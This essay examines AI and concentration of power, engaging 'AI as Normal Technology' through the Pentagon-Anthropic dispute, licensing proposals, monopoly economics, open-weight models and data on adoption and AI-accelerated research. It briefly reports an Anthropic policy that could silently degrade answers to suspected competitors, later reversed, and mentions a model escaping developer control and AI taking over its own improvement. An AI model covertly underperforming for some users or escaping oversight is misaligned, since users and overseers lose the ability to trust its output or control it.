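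The case is awkward evidence against nonproliferation because nobody in the dispute was trying to stop Claude from spreading. Hegseth wanted fewer limits on its use, while Anthropic insisted on restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan warn about controls on who may release a model to the public, but the removal order covered the Pentagon's supply chain and did not forbid Anthropic to release Claude. The case does show that the executive can use its purchasing power and a law that predates ChatGPT to put severe pressure on an AI company. Avoiding nonproliferation policies would not prevent this kind of control.

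The case better supports the narrower claim that officials could stretch a licensing law to put pressure on AI companies. Two judges read a law about sabotage as covering a company that had openly declined a contract term. A licensing law would give officials much more leverage over companies. The Pentagon could exclude Claude from its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but a licensing authority could keep a model off the entire market. A company waiting for approval of its next model would have found it far harder to refuse Hegseth in February.

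The government also has a legitimate worry. If the armed forces come to depend on a model, its maker's contract terms can limit decisions that elected officials are supposed to answer for. A licensing system that left only two or three developers would make this worse, since the Pentagon would have fewer alternatives. With many developers, the Pentagon can change suppliers, and a supplier that loses its business has other customers.

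### The case for some restriction

Wide access to AI distributes power, but it also lets more people cause harm. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that users can download and customise until few safeguards remain. They also report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released.

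Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions give defenders a few months at most. The value of that time depends on what defenders need to do. A software company can fix a newly discovered flaw in days or weeks, so a few months' warning might determine whether an attack succeeds. Replacing the encryption used across the internet takes years. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. If a practical version appeared, a short delay would help protect only a few critical systems.

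Access to AI can also be narrow without government restrictions. A company that considers its best model too dangerous to sell can keep using it privately, and then its own staff decide who benefits. With outside testing, other people would at least know what the company has.

Thompson also raises the possibility that the first country to develop AI that can improve itself could gain a lasting advantage in global power. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has put the chance of such AI being developed by 2028 at 60%. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would have this effect. But anyone who takes the scenario seriously has a reason to restrict AI to prevent concentrated power, since slowing the leader gives everyone else time to catch up.

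### Amodei's proposals as a test

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, set out principles for a law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Stanton (2026) gives the details in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check each model for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee. A "speed limit" would stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help develop its successors. VandeHei and Allen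 put the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. The law would also moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

Several of these measures would probably not concentrate power. Testers and embedded evaluators give outsiders information that only the companies now have. A fixed waiting period gives officials little discretion because it ends on a known date, and the leading company loses the most from it. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on future ones. The industry-wide pace is harder to judge because, depending on who set it, it could resemble an agreement among competitors to stop competing, which would benefit whichever company was ahead when it began.

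Amodei would also let the government block the training or release of a model that posed an "unacceptable risk", which amounts to a licence. This has two of Kapoor and Narayanan's three marks, because it is precautionary and applies to developers rather than to the people who might misuse their models. It would avoid the third if Congress enacted it and officials followed the well-defined administrative process that Amodei wants as a protection against arbitrary and secretive decisions. The Pentagon case is a reason for some caution about relying on process alone, since Anthropic says that Hegseth ignored the process in the 2018 law.

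A tighter legal standard would limit officials more, and Anthropic has already drafted one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026), relaying a report in Politico, describes a confidential draft that the company showed to lawmakers. Under it, the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. This is the sort of clear line that Kapoor and Narayanan ask for. Safety advocates strongly objected. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic then said it would revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI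 safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The dispute exposed a trade-off, because every limit that keeps officials from abusing the power also keeps conscientious officials from using it early.

#### Who would benefit

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. Fixed costs do take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If testing a model cost $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on the test, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend all of it.

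But that start-up pays only if the law applies to it, and Amodei's proposals concern frontier models. The difficult case is a small company that customises a powerful open-weight model. If the law exempts it, Sacks's objection mostly disappears, but so does protection against the downloadable models that worry safety advocates. If the law covers it, the government has to supervise thousands of small developers, and many of them will give up. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is strongest here, because closing the gap would take the kind of wide and continuing control they predict.

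Critics with other views also suspect self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September, by pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Karpf wants governments rather than the industry to regulate AI. Hashim also saw Anthropic's business interests behind the October draft but thought the draft too weak, whereas Sacks considers the November plan too burdensome. Both could be right about the motive, but a rule's effect on concentration depends on which companies it excludes, and a selfish company can support a rule that excludes none.

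Amodei has accepted some limits on what Anthropic could gain. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with the law should not shield a company from lawsuits. The October draft would have overridden some state laws.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval. Liability does well on Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria because courts impose it through an established process, usually after harm has occurred. But it favors large companies, which can more easily pay for lawyers and insurance. It also offers little protection against an attack whose damage exceeds the developer's assets. Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

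On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested something closer to true nonproliferation. They called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans, with companies proving that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Somebody would have to define those thresholds and measure every serious developer against them indefinitely. Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about permanent authority applies much more directly to this idea than to a 90-day wait.

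None of these proposals is law. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority, but Trump could veto what they pass. The few companies now developing frontier AI got there without a licensing system to keep their rivals out.

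## Power concentrated by markets and governments

Narayanan and Kapoor say much less about power that becomes concentrated without restrictions on AI. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they list it as a systemic harm and otherwise mention it mostly in passing. In the most concrete passage, they imagine a company whose AI agent controls almost every consumer device and, through some fault, causes a catastrophic loss of data. The company's carelessness would eventually put it out of business, but it could do enormous damage first. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the company's size a bigger problem than the possibility of an accident, and say this is why their policies emphasise decentralisation.

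"AI as Normal Technology" doesn't explain how the company got so large. It might have built the best model, or sold the devices long before it had any AI. Companies that build models gain power when rivals can't afford to compete or customers can't easily leave. Companies that use AI, and their owners, gain power when software takes over work they used to pay people to do. Governments gain power when watching and administering their citizens becomes cheaper. A policy that weakens one of these groups can strengthen another.

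### What a normal monopoly looked like

Thompson cites railways, Standard Oil and AT&T as normal monopolies that required government intervention. Narayanan and Kapoor mention none of them, but railways are a useful comparison because people who fear an AI monopoly think AI has similar costs.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, explain the economics of natural monopolies, which are markets that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, and two firms would split Q into Q1 and Q2, the condition is C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2). Suppose a railway line costs $100 million to build and each train costs $1,000 to run. One company running 10,000 trains spends $110 million. Two companies with their own lines, running 5,000 trains each, spend $210 million between them. If they compete on price, fares fall towards the cost of running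 a train and neither company recovers the cost of its track, so investors have little reason to build the second line.

American farmers with only one railway nearby had to pay what it charged. Congress responded with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which required reasonable rates and created a federal commission to enforce them, but the commission had no clear power to set maximum rates until 1906. In the meantime the financial panic of 1893 bankrupted many railways, and bankers led by J. P. Morgan reorganised them into larger systems. According to a textbook that Goldstein and Salib quote, trucks considerably eroded the railways' cost advantage in the 1920s. Even so, Congress extended regulation to truckers in 1935 and did not free most railway rates until 1980.

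New technology undermined the monopoly, as optimists about AI would expect, and Congress dealt with it through ordinary legislation. But some forty years passed between the first federal law and the spread of trucking, so a farmer could have paid a monopolist's rates for an entire working life. A technology can be "normal" and still cause harm on that scale, and the law meant to remedy the harm can come late and remain in force too long.

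### What keeps model builders ahead

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argued in *Artificial Power* (June 2025) that concentration in the industry was lasting. It said that new companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had seemed likely to disrupt the industry, but that two years later the leading group had hardly changed. Microsoft, Google and Meta were still among the leaders, while OpenAI relied on backing from Microsoft, and Anthropic on backing from Amazon and Google.

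The main reason is computing power. Larger models need more of it, both to train and to answer each question. *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, a chapter of the same AI Now Institute report, explains that this need drove OpenAI and Anthropic into partnerships with cloud companies, which rent out computing from their data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can therefore profit whichever developer has the best model. The institute thinks they benefit from the boom in data centres even if AI disappoints.

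These companies also control distribution, because they own products that people already use. The AI Now Institute describes cloud companies that automatically upgrade business customers to new AI features and raise the price, as Google did with its Workspace office software. A rival with a slightly better assistant has to persuade those customers to pay for a second one. Control of distribution also gives AI companies power over suppliers. Narayanan and Kapoor say many deals between AI companies and news publishers have been exploitative, partly because the publishers can't bargain collectively.

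Customers may also come to depend on a model they can't inspect. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes an Anthropic policy that could silently make some answers worse when a user appeared to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski objects less to the choice itself than to the company having "assumed the decision was theirs to make". The case is small, but it links dependence to competition because the affected customers were potential rivals. Public criticism worked because people found out about the policy, whereas customers who don't know about such a policy have no reason to look for another supplier.

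The AI Now Institute's claim that the industry lacked a consistent revenue stream is out of date. By March 2026 OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion, according to a report in The Information that Goldstein and Salib cite. This strengthens the institute's larger argument, though. The institute had described the companies' power as real but also "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption", and companies with large revenues are harder to disrupt.

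### The case against a natural monopoly

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam, who spent thirteen years at Microsoft, thinks the market will stay competitive. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, an interview published on 2 November, Naam (2026) argues that language models don't lock users in as operating systems do. An operating system gets harder to leave as developers write more programs for it. Language models take instructions in ordinary language, so a user can give the same request to a different model. Naam concludes that switching can continue to take almost no effort or expense. Competition between several companies with closed models already makes a monopoly less likely, and open-weight models reduce the likelihood further.

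Naam's preference for many competing AIs is also political. Naam was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up hearing family stories about a government that routinely lied to its citizens. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, published in July, Naam argues that the fear of concentrated power rests on more than a century of history, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor rank the risks similarly. However, a history of tyranny is evidence that concentrated power is dangerous and provides little evidence about whether AI will concentrate it.

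Goldstein and Salib give more of the economic argument, mainly in reply to the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, who think AI may be a natural monopoly and want the government to act before one forms. Goldstein and Salib put the costs of a leading model at roughly $1 billion for training and $5 billion for answering users' questions, against more than $10 billion in revenue. If two companies each trained such a model and split the users evenly, total costs would rise from $6 billion to $7 billion, or about 17%, compared with 91% for the second line in the railway example above. On these numbers, one AI company would still be slightly cheaper than two, which meets the formal condition for a natural monopoly, but the saving is too small to keep a determined rival out.

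The calculation depends on what counts as a fixed cost, and it leaves out research. Leading AI companies were still losing money when Goldstein and Salib wrote, and they attributed the losses mainly to spending on research, development and growth. If every serious competitor has to repeat that spending each year to stay near the front, it should count as a fixed cost, like the cost of laying track, and the market looks rather more like a railway.

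Goldstein and Salib's better argument is that a company can skip the most expensive part of AI development by entering the market late. GPT-4, the best language model of 2023, cost OpenAI over $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a considerably better model that it had trained for just over $5 million. Critics pointed out that DeepSeek's figure omits the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure omits research too, and that others can now copy DeepSeek's method. They cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that better techniques halve training costs every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $12.5 million two years later.

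The same trend doesn't make it cheaper to build the leading models. Goldstein and Salib also cite an Epoch AI analysis that found computing costs for the largest models were doubling every eight months. Competitors can therefore match last year's best model more easily, even as building this year's gets harder. How much power the leading developers have depends on how much they gain from being ahead for a short time.

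Another feared route to monopoly runs through data. A popular product would collect more data from its users, which would improve the model and attract still more users. Goldstein and Salib think this matters less since developers began to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Progress then depends largely on how well engineers design the practice problems. Past competition also supports their case. In 2017 Google had the money, the computers and a newly invented design that underlies today's language models, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Prices fell too: by Goldstein and Salib's account, OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens of input for its best model in January 2025 and $1.25 for a better one that August. (Tokens are the fragments of words that models process.)

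Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, and these are the markets that matter most to the AI Now Institute. Both accounts could therefore be right, since many companies might compete fiercely to sell models while paying the same few suppliers for computing. Goldstein and Salib do note that Google's own chips now challenge Nvidia's near-monopoly, so chip suppliers can face competition too.

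Goldstein and Salib would leave any market power alone for now, because the prospect of some monopoly profit encourages companies to innovate. Narechania and Sitaraman worry that a company that has already consolidated its position will fight regulation more effectively. The history of the railways offers some support to each side, since Congress took nearly two decades to give its commission real power over rates and much longer to take it away. But even if Goldstein and Salib's argument is entirely right, it doesn't settle the question of power. In one future they describe, AI companies have no monopoly and razor-thin profit margins, and "nonetheless are immensely powerful".

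### Cheap models from China

In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that open-weight models lag behind the leading models by a few months at most. Goldstein and Salib estimate a lag of about six months, and infer that a leading company can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no open-weight model can yet do. Several of the open-weight models that keep this range of tasks small are Chinese, including DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen.

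Some American companies use such models. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap. This is only one company, but the example supports Naam's argument, since Airbnb could afford the leading American models and still had an alternative.

Naam's claim about switching is less convincing for businesses than for individuals. A person who chats with a model can change to another in a minute, but a company that has customised a model, connected it to its records and trained its staff to use it would have to redo much of that work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect productive use of AI to require this sort of reorganisation, so by their own account switching should get more expensive as businesses adopt AI more deeply.

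Once a customer has downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it or quietly make its answers worse, as Anthropic's policy could have done. But the customer still depends on the developer for the next version, and the developer can stop giving its models away. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models, but in September 2025 it launched Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, without releasing the weights. One launch doesn't establish a trend, but competition from open-weight models depends on the business plans of a fairly small number of companies.

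Governments could also reduce competition. If Congress barred American companies from using Chinese models before good American open models could replace them, those companies would have to go back to the suppliers whose power Naam hopes open weights will limit.

### Who pays for the computers

Building models on this scale requires a lot of borrowed and invested money, much of it from companies that also sell to AI developers. OpenAI's $110 billion funding round in February 2026 included Amazon, which rents out computing, and Nvidia, which makes the chips. Such deals can be circular. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales, but no outside customer has paid for anything yet. If other investors take the sales as a sign of demand, they may invest more.

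The AI Now Institute called the AI boom a bubble in 2025 and said AI companies were trying to reduce their risk through government subsidies and steady public contracts, often for prisons or the armed forces. A company with such contracts has some income even if ordinary customers decide that AI isn't worth the price, and taxpayers then bear part of the loss. The company also has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the government.

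Readily available capital has helped competition so far by letting OpenAI and Anthropic challenge Google. Goldstein and Salib see nothing sinister in where this capital comes from, since successful older ventures usually fund new ones, and they point out that Microsoft and OpenAI are often in conflict. But a developer that needs new funding every year or so is in a weak position if its investors are also its suppliers.

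A crash might not disperse power either. The panic of 1893 concentrated control of American railways, because solvent buyers and bankers took over the ones that failed. In AI, developers that rely on outside funding would probably fail before cloud companies that have profits from other businesses, and the cloud companies could then hire the developers' staff and buy their computers cheaply. If so, the AI Now Institute is too hopeful in treating the AI industry's fragility as an opportunity for the industry's opponents.

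### Employers and owners

A company that merely uses AI gains power by replacing labour with capital. For example, a firm that processes insurance claims might take in $100 million a year and spend $60 million on wages and $30 million on everything else, leaving a profit of $10 million. If it replaces half its staff with AI that costs $6 million a year, wages fall to $30 million and profit rises to $34 million.

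The extra $24 million might not stay with the owners. If rival firms do the same and compete on price, the firm's revenue could fall to $76 million. Its profit would then return to $10 million, and customers would get the whole saving. If only one company sold suitable AI, it could raise its price from $6 million to nearly $30 million and take most of the saving. Model builders, employers and customers compete for the same money, and the largest share tends to go to whichever group faces the least competition. The remaining workers don't gain in any of these cases, and the share of the firm's revenue going to workers falls from 60% to 30%, or to 39% if prices fall.

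Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the dismissed staff can move to work that machines can't yet do. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they noted substantial job losses in only a few occupations, such as copywriting and translation. But workers lose influence as well as wages. Staff have some say in how a business operates when they can stop it by walking out, and they have less once software could replace them, even if the employer never buys the software.

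The AI Now Institute also considers the people about whom AI makes decisions. It argues that more than a decade of automated systems in banking, hiring and criminal justice has concentrated power among the organisations that deploy them, because people often can't see how a system judged them or contest the result. In the insurance firm, a claimant who once argued with a clerk might now have nobody to argue with. None of this requires a monopoly in AI models, and cheaper models mean more employers can afford to use AI this way.

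### Governments and their citizens

Price matters even more for surveillance. Suppose each of a city's one million people sends 50 messages a day, and the government wants to read all 50 million. If one person can read 2,000 messages a day, the government needs 25,000 readers. If the average message is 40 tokens long, a model could do the same work by reading two billion tokens, which would cost $2,500 a day at the August 2025 price that Goldstein and Salib give, $1.25 per million tokens. Intercepting the messages and acting on whatever the model flags would cost more, but the reading itself would be a trivial expense.

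Cheaper administration can also remove a limit on government power. Governments have always needed many officials to carry out their orders, and officials can delay, leak or refuse. Software that processes benefits or selects people for deportation leaves fewer people in a position to do so. The AI Now Institute sees something like this in the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that President Trump created in January 2025. It accuses the technology industry's leaders of breaking apart the federal government and raiding citizens' data in the name of efficiency. It also describes AI as frequently coercive in immigration enforcement, where officials already routinely violated legal norms.

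In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite DOGE's use of AI, which they say included "many dubious applications", and a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law as examples of governments losing public trust by moving too quickly. They also warn against moving too slowly. People already ask chatbots about taxes and welfare, and if agencies offer nothing better, private companies may end up performing basic functions of government with less accountability. That danger is real, and it would shift power to the companies that build the models. But their advice to strike a "fine balance" on speed assumes that a government wants to serve its citizens, and a government that wants to control them could also adopt AI at a sensible pace and do it well.

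Narayanan and Kapoor also classify surveillance and authoritarianism as harms below the level of catastrophe. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie define catastrophic risks as harms to a very large population from which recovery is still possible. They write that AI surveillance could enable authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people, which they count as catastrophic. By that definition, some of the harms at the top of Narayanan and Kapoor's ranking are also catastrophic risks, so the ranking no longer separates two distinct kinds of danger.

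Open-weight models do much to limit the power of model builders, but they give little protection against governments. Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance because it controlled the terms of sale. If a government downloads an open-weight model instead, no supplier can refuse. Naam would answer that citizens also get powerful AI and can use it to defend themselves. That helps against hackers, but much less against a government, which also has the police, tax records and the power to compel companies to hand over data.

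### Explanation and list

Narayanan and Kapoor explain a good deal about the market for models in their argument against nonproliferation. They expect models to spread despite restrictions, mainly because know-how is widespread and training costs are falling. These are equally good reasons to think that no company will monopolise models if governments leave the market alone. The evidence on open-weight models mostly supports them.

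If so, most of the concentrated power on Narayanan and Kapoor's list has to come from employers and governments, or from the owners of chips, data centres and distribution. That fits their view that AI's harms arise in deployment. But they hardly explain how power becomes concentrated in those places, beyond observing that people use AI to advance their own interests. Self-interest exists in every industry and government, so it can't explain why a competitive industry would pass its savings to customers while a concentrated one keeps them, or why one government would use a cheap model to answer questions about taxes and another would use it to read everyone's messages. Competition law, labour unions, courts and elections presumably account for much of the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor want to strengthen several of these institutions, but their essay lists the concentrated power of employers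 and governments without analysing it.

The remedies in "AI as Normal Technology" also address some kinds of power concentration better than others. The paper proposes open model releases to promote competition, but these weaken model builders, which by its own reasoning are the group least likely to become a monopoly. Redistribution and taxes on AI companies would capture some of the gains that go to owners. Cheaper and more widely available models help governments that use AI against their own citizens.

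## How fast and how unevenly AI is being adopted

How much power employers and governments gain from AI depends on how heavily they use it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect deep, productive use to take decades to spread, while others say AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology. The two sides disagree about current as well as future adoption, partly because they count different things.

### Deployment and diffusion

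In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion. Deployment gives people access to a capability. A company such as OpenAI can deploy a new chatbot feature to hundreds of millions of people almost instantly. Diffusion depends on how many of them use the feature, how long they use it and what they use it for, and it also requires them and their employers to change how they work.

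Narayanan and Kapoor criticise a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Facebook, Spotify or Netflix. They think the comparison is unfair because a social network is of little use until other people join it, Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix required a subscription. ChatGPT then apparently took about a year to gain its next 100 million users, so its growth fell from about 50 million a month to about eight million. Two months is also too short for anyone to reorganise their work around a new tool.

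In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor cited the use of "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, as evidence of slow diffusion. Almost a year after these models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. That figure is now weak evidence of slow diffusion, because it mostly reflected how few people change a default setting. When GPT-5 began switching automatically between quick and slower models in August 2025, the use of thinking models rose dramatically without anyone having to learn anything.

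They also cited surveys of doctors by the American Medical Association. A majority of doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The one-point difference could be chance, and the models have changed a lot since. Newer figures suggest that medicine is no longer slow to try AI. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which uses US Census Bureau data, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses were using AI by early October 2026, up from 18.1% the previous November. But that figure doesn't distinguish clinics that use AI only for dictation from those that rely on it for diagnosis.

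Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI feels different from earlier technologies. Computers were expensive in the 1990s, so most people had a few years to get used to the internet before they had it at home. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has probably made diffusion slightly faster, and has made it feel much faster than it is.

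### What businesses report

The Census Bureau asks American businesses about AI every two weeks. Each survey goes to 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million, so any one business answers every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). In September 2023, 3.7% said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 the share had reached about 10% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the bureau broadened the question to cover any business function, and the measured share jumped to about 18%, mostly because of the new wording.

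The new series has also risen steadily. Kent Applied reports that 17.3% of all businesses used AI in November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026, up 7.3 percentage points in under eleven months. At that pace, half of American businesses would be using AI by about the end of 2029. Short-term movements have misled people before. In September 2025, as Willison recalls, the investment firm Apollo published a chart that appeared to show large companies cutting back on AI, but their use has since climbed.

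Adoption by half of all businesses within three years would seem fast, but the survey measures how widely businesses use AI much better than how deeply they use it. It counts a business as a user if one employee has asked a chatbot to draft an advertisement. Similarly, a factory that had replaced its steam engine with an electric motor would have counted as electrified long before anyone redesigned the building.

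*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how deeply firms use AI. It surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. That share is far higher than the Census Bureau's, presumably because the samples and questions differ. More than two-thirds of the executives regularly used AI themselves, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

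This combination of wide use and small effects is more or less what Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis predicts, but the evidence has two weaknesses. Executives' own hours may be a poor guide to AI use by a software team or a call centre in the same firm. The evidence also covers three years ending in early 2026, and for most of that time AI agents could do much less than they can now. The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, which would be noticeable but far from transformative.

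*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), a newsletter post by a scholar of technology studies, calls the pattern of adoption so far ordinary and even boring. Hype gets people to experiment, a few early adopters show what a tool can do, and most people wait until its usefulness is obvious. The post is a conference talk based on earlier sociology and offers no new measurements. It points out that when employers force a tool on their staff, the managers are the ones adopting it. An employer can impose AI on thousands of people faster than they would have chosen it, and surveys of businesses cannot distinguish imposed use from voluntary use.

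### Employment

The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that in the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% said AI had increased their employment and 2.6% said AI had reduced it. Two years later the shares were 2.3% and 2.0%, and 95.7% reported no change. The answers were similar for firms of different sizes. In every sector except information, at least 92% reported no change.

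The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, which summarises a Census Bureau paper, adds that 66% of the firms using AI mainly used it to help people with tasks. But the firms' answers to the bureau don't show how many jobs each one lost to AI.

The survey answers could also overstate or understate AI's effect on jobs. A company that over-hired might blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. A company that stops replacing people who leave might not attribute this to AI, and the survey does not reach the people it would have hired. The figures give little sign that AI had caused mass job losses by early 2026, but they are much weaker evidence about its effect on people looking for their first job.

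Executives and employees also disagree about how AI will affect employment. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives, who decide whom to hire, expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. The employees' forecast may still be right.

### Inside the AI companies

Companies that build AI are among its heaviest users. In his Seoul keynote, Narayanan told an audience of AI researchers that the question of how to adapt "has been hitting our community first". *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, the company's tool for handing multi-step work to AI agents. Outside OpenAI, use remained lower and more uneven, but the number of active users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Growth was fastest among people other than software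 developers.

Inside OpenAI, the median researcher produced more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role 13 times as much. Johnston and colleagues, several of whom work for OpenAI, measured this output in tokens, which don't show how valuable the output was.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that in mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. Adoption was therefore very uneven even at OpenAI. The company's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each day that a person worked. This figure measures running time, and an agent can spend all day on an experiment that fails, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described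 it as more than three days of research output.

By October, the median OpenAI researcher's use had reached $2,400 a day at list prices, according to the company's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published on 18 November. The median had doubled twice in about two months, which fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year for each researcher. OpenAI presumably pays much less than list price to run its own models, but a town council or small manufacturer that wanted to work this way would have to pay close to the full amount.

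The agents are also getting more reliable. OpenAI estimates that in October they completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

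That range matters for Narayanan's distinction between an agent that fails predictably and one that fails at random. If OpenAI knows that its agents are good at monitoring tasks and bad at tasks involving serving code, it can assign work accordingly, but it still needs someone to catch the one in five monitoring tasks that go wrong. In September the company said that people still set its research priorities and that high-level planning made up very little of its agents' output.

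#### The acceleration at Anthropic

OpenAI's figures show how much its researchers use AI, but not how much faster their research goes. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure this at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

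Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on METR's main measure, an index combining many benchmarks, have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and analysed internal data. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain it.

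The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different reasonable choices of analysis, and including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Some acceleration looks likely, but the 80% figure is an informed judgement that readers have to take on trust.

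If the doubling is real, AI must be speeding up individual researchers considerably more than twofold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If computing power kept growing at its old rate while overall progress doubled, methods must have improved more than twice as fast. Because METR's estimate is uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

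Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × computing power). If computing power stays fixed, doubling the rate takes four times as much labour. After allowing for good ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates a speed-up of perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

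The two numbers agree surprisingly well, but one comes from an assumed formula and the other from people's impressions of their own work. In METR's May survey of AI use (METR, 2026), the median respondent thought AI tools had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, and METR saw reasons to doubt even that estimate.

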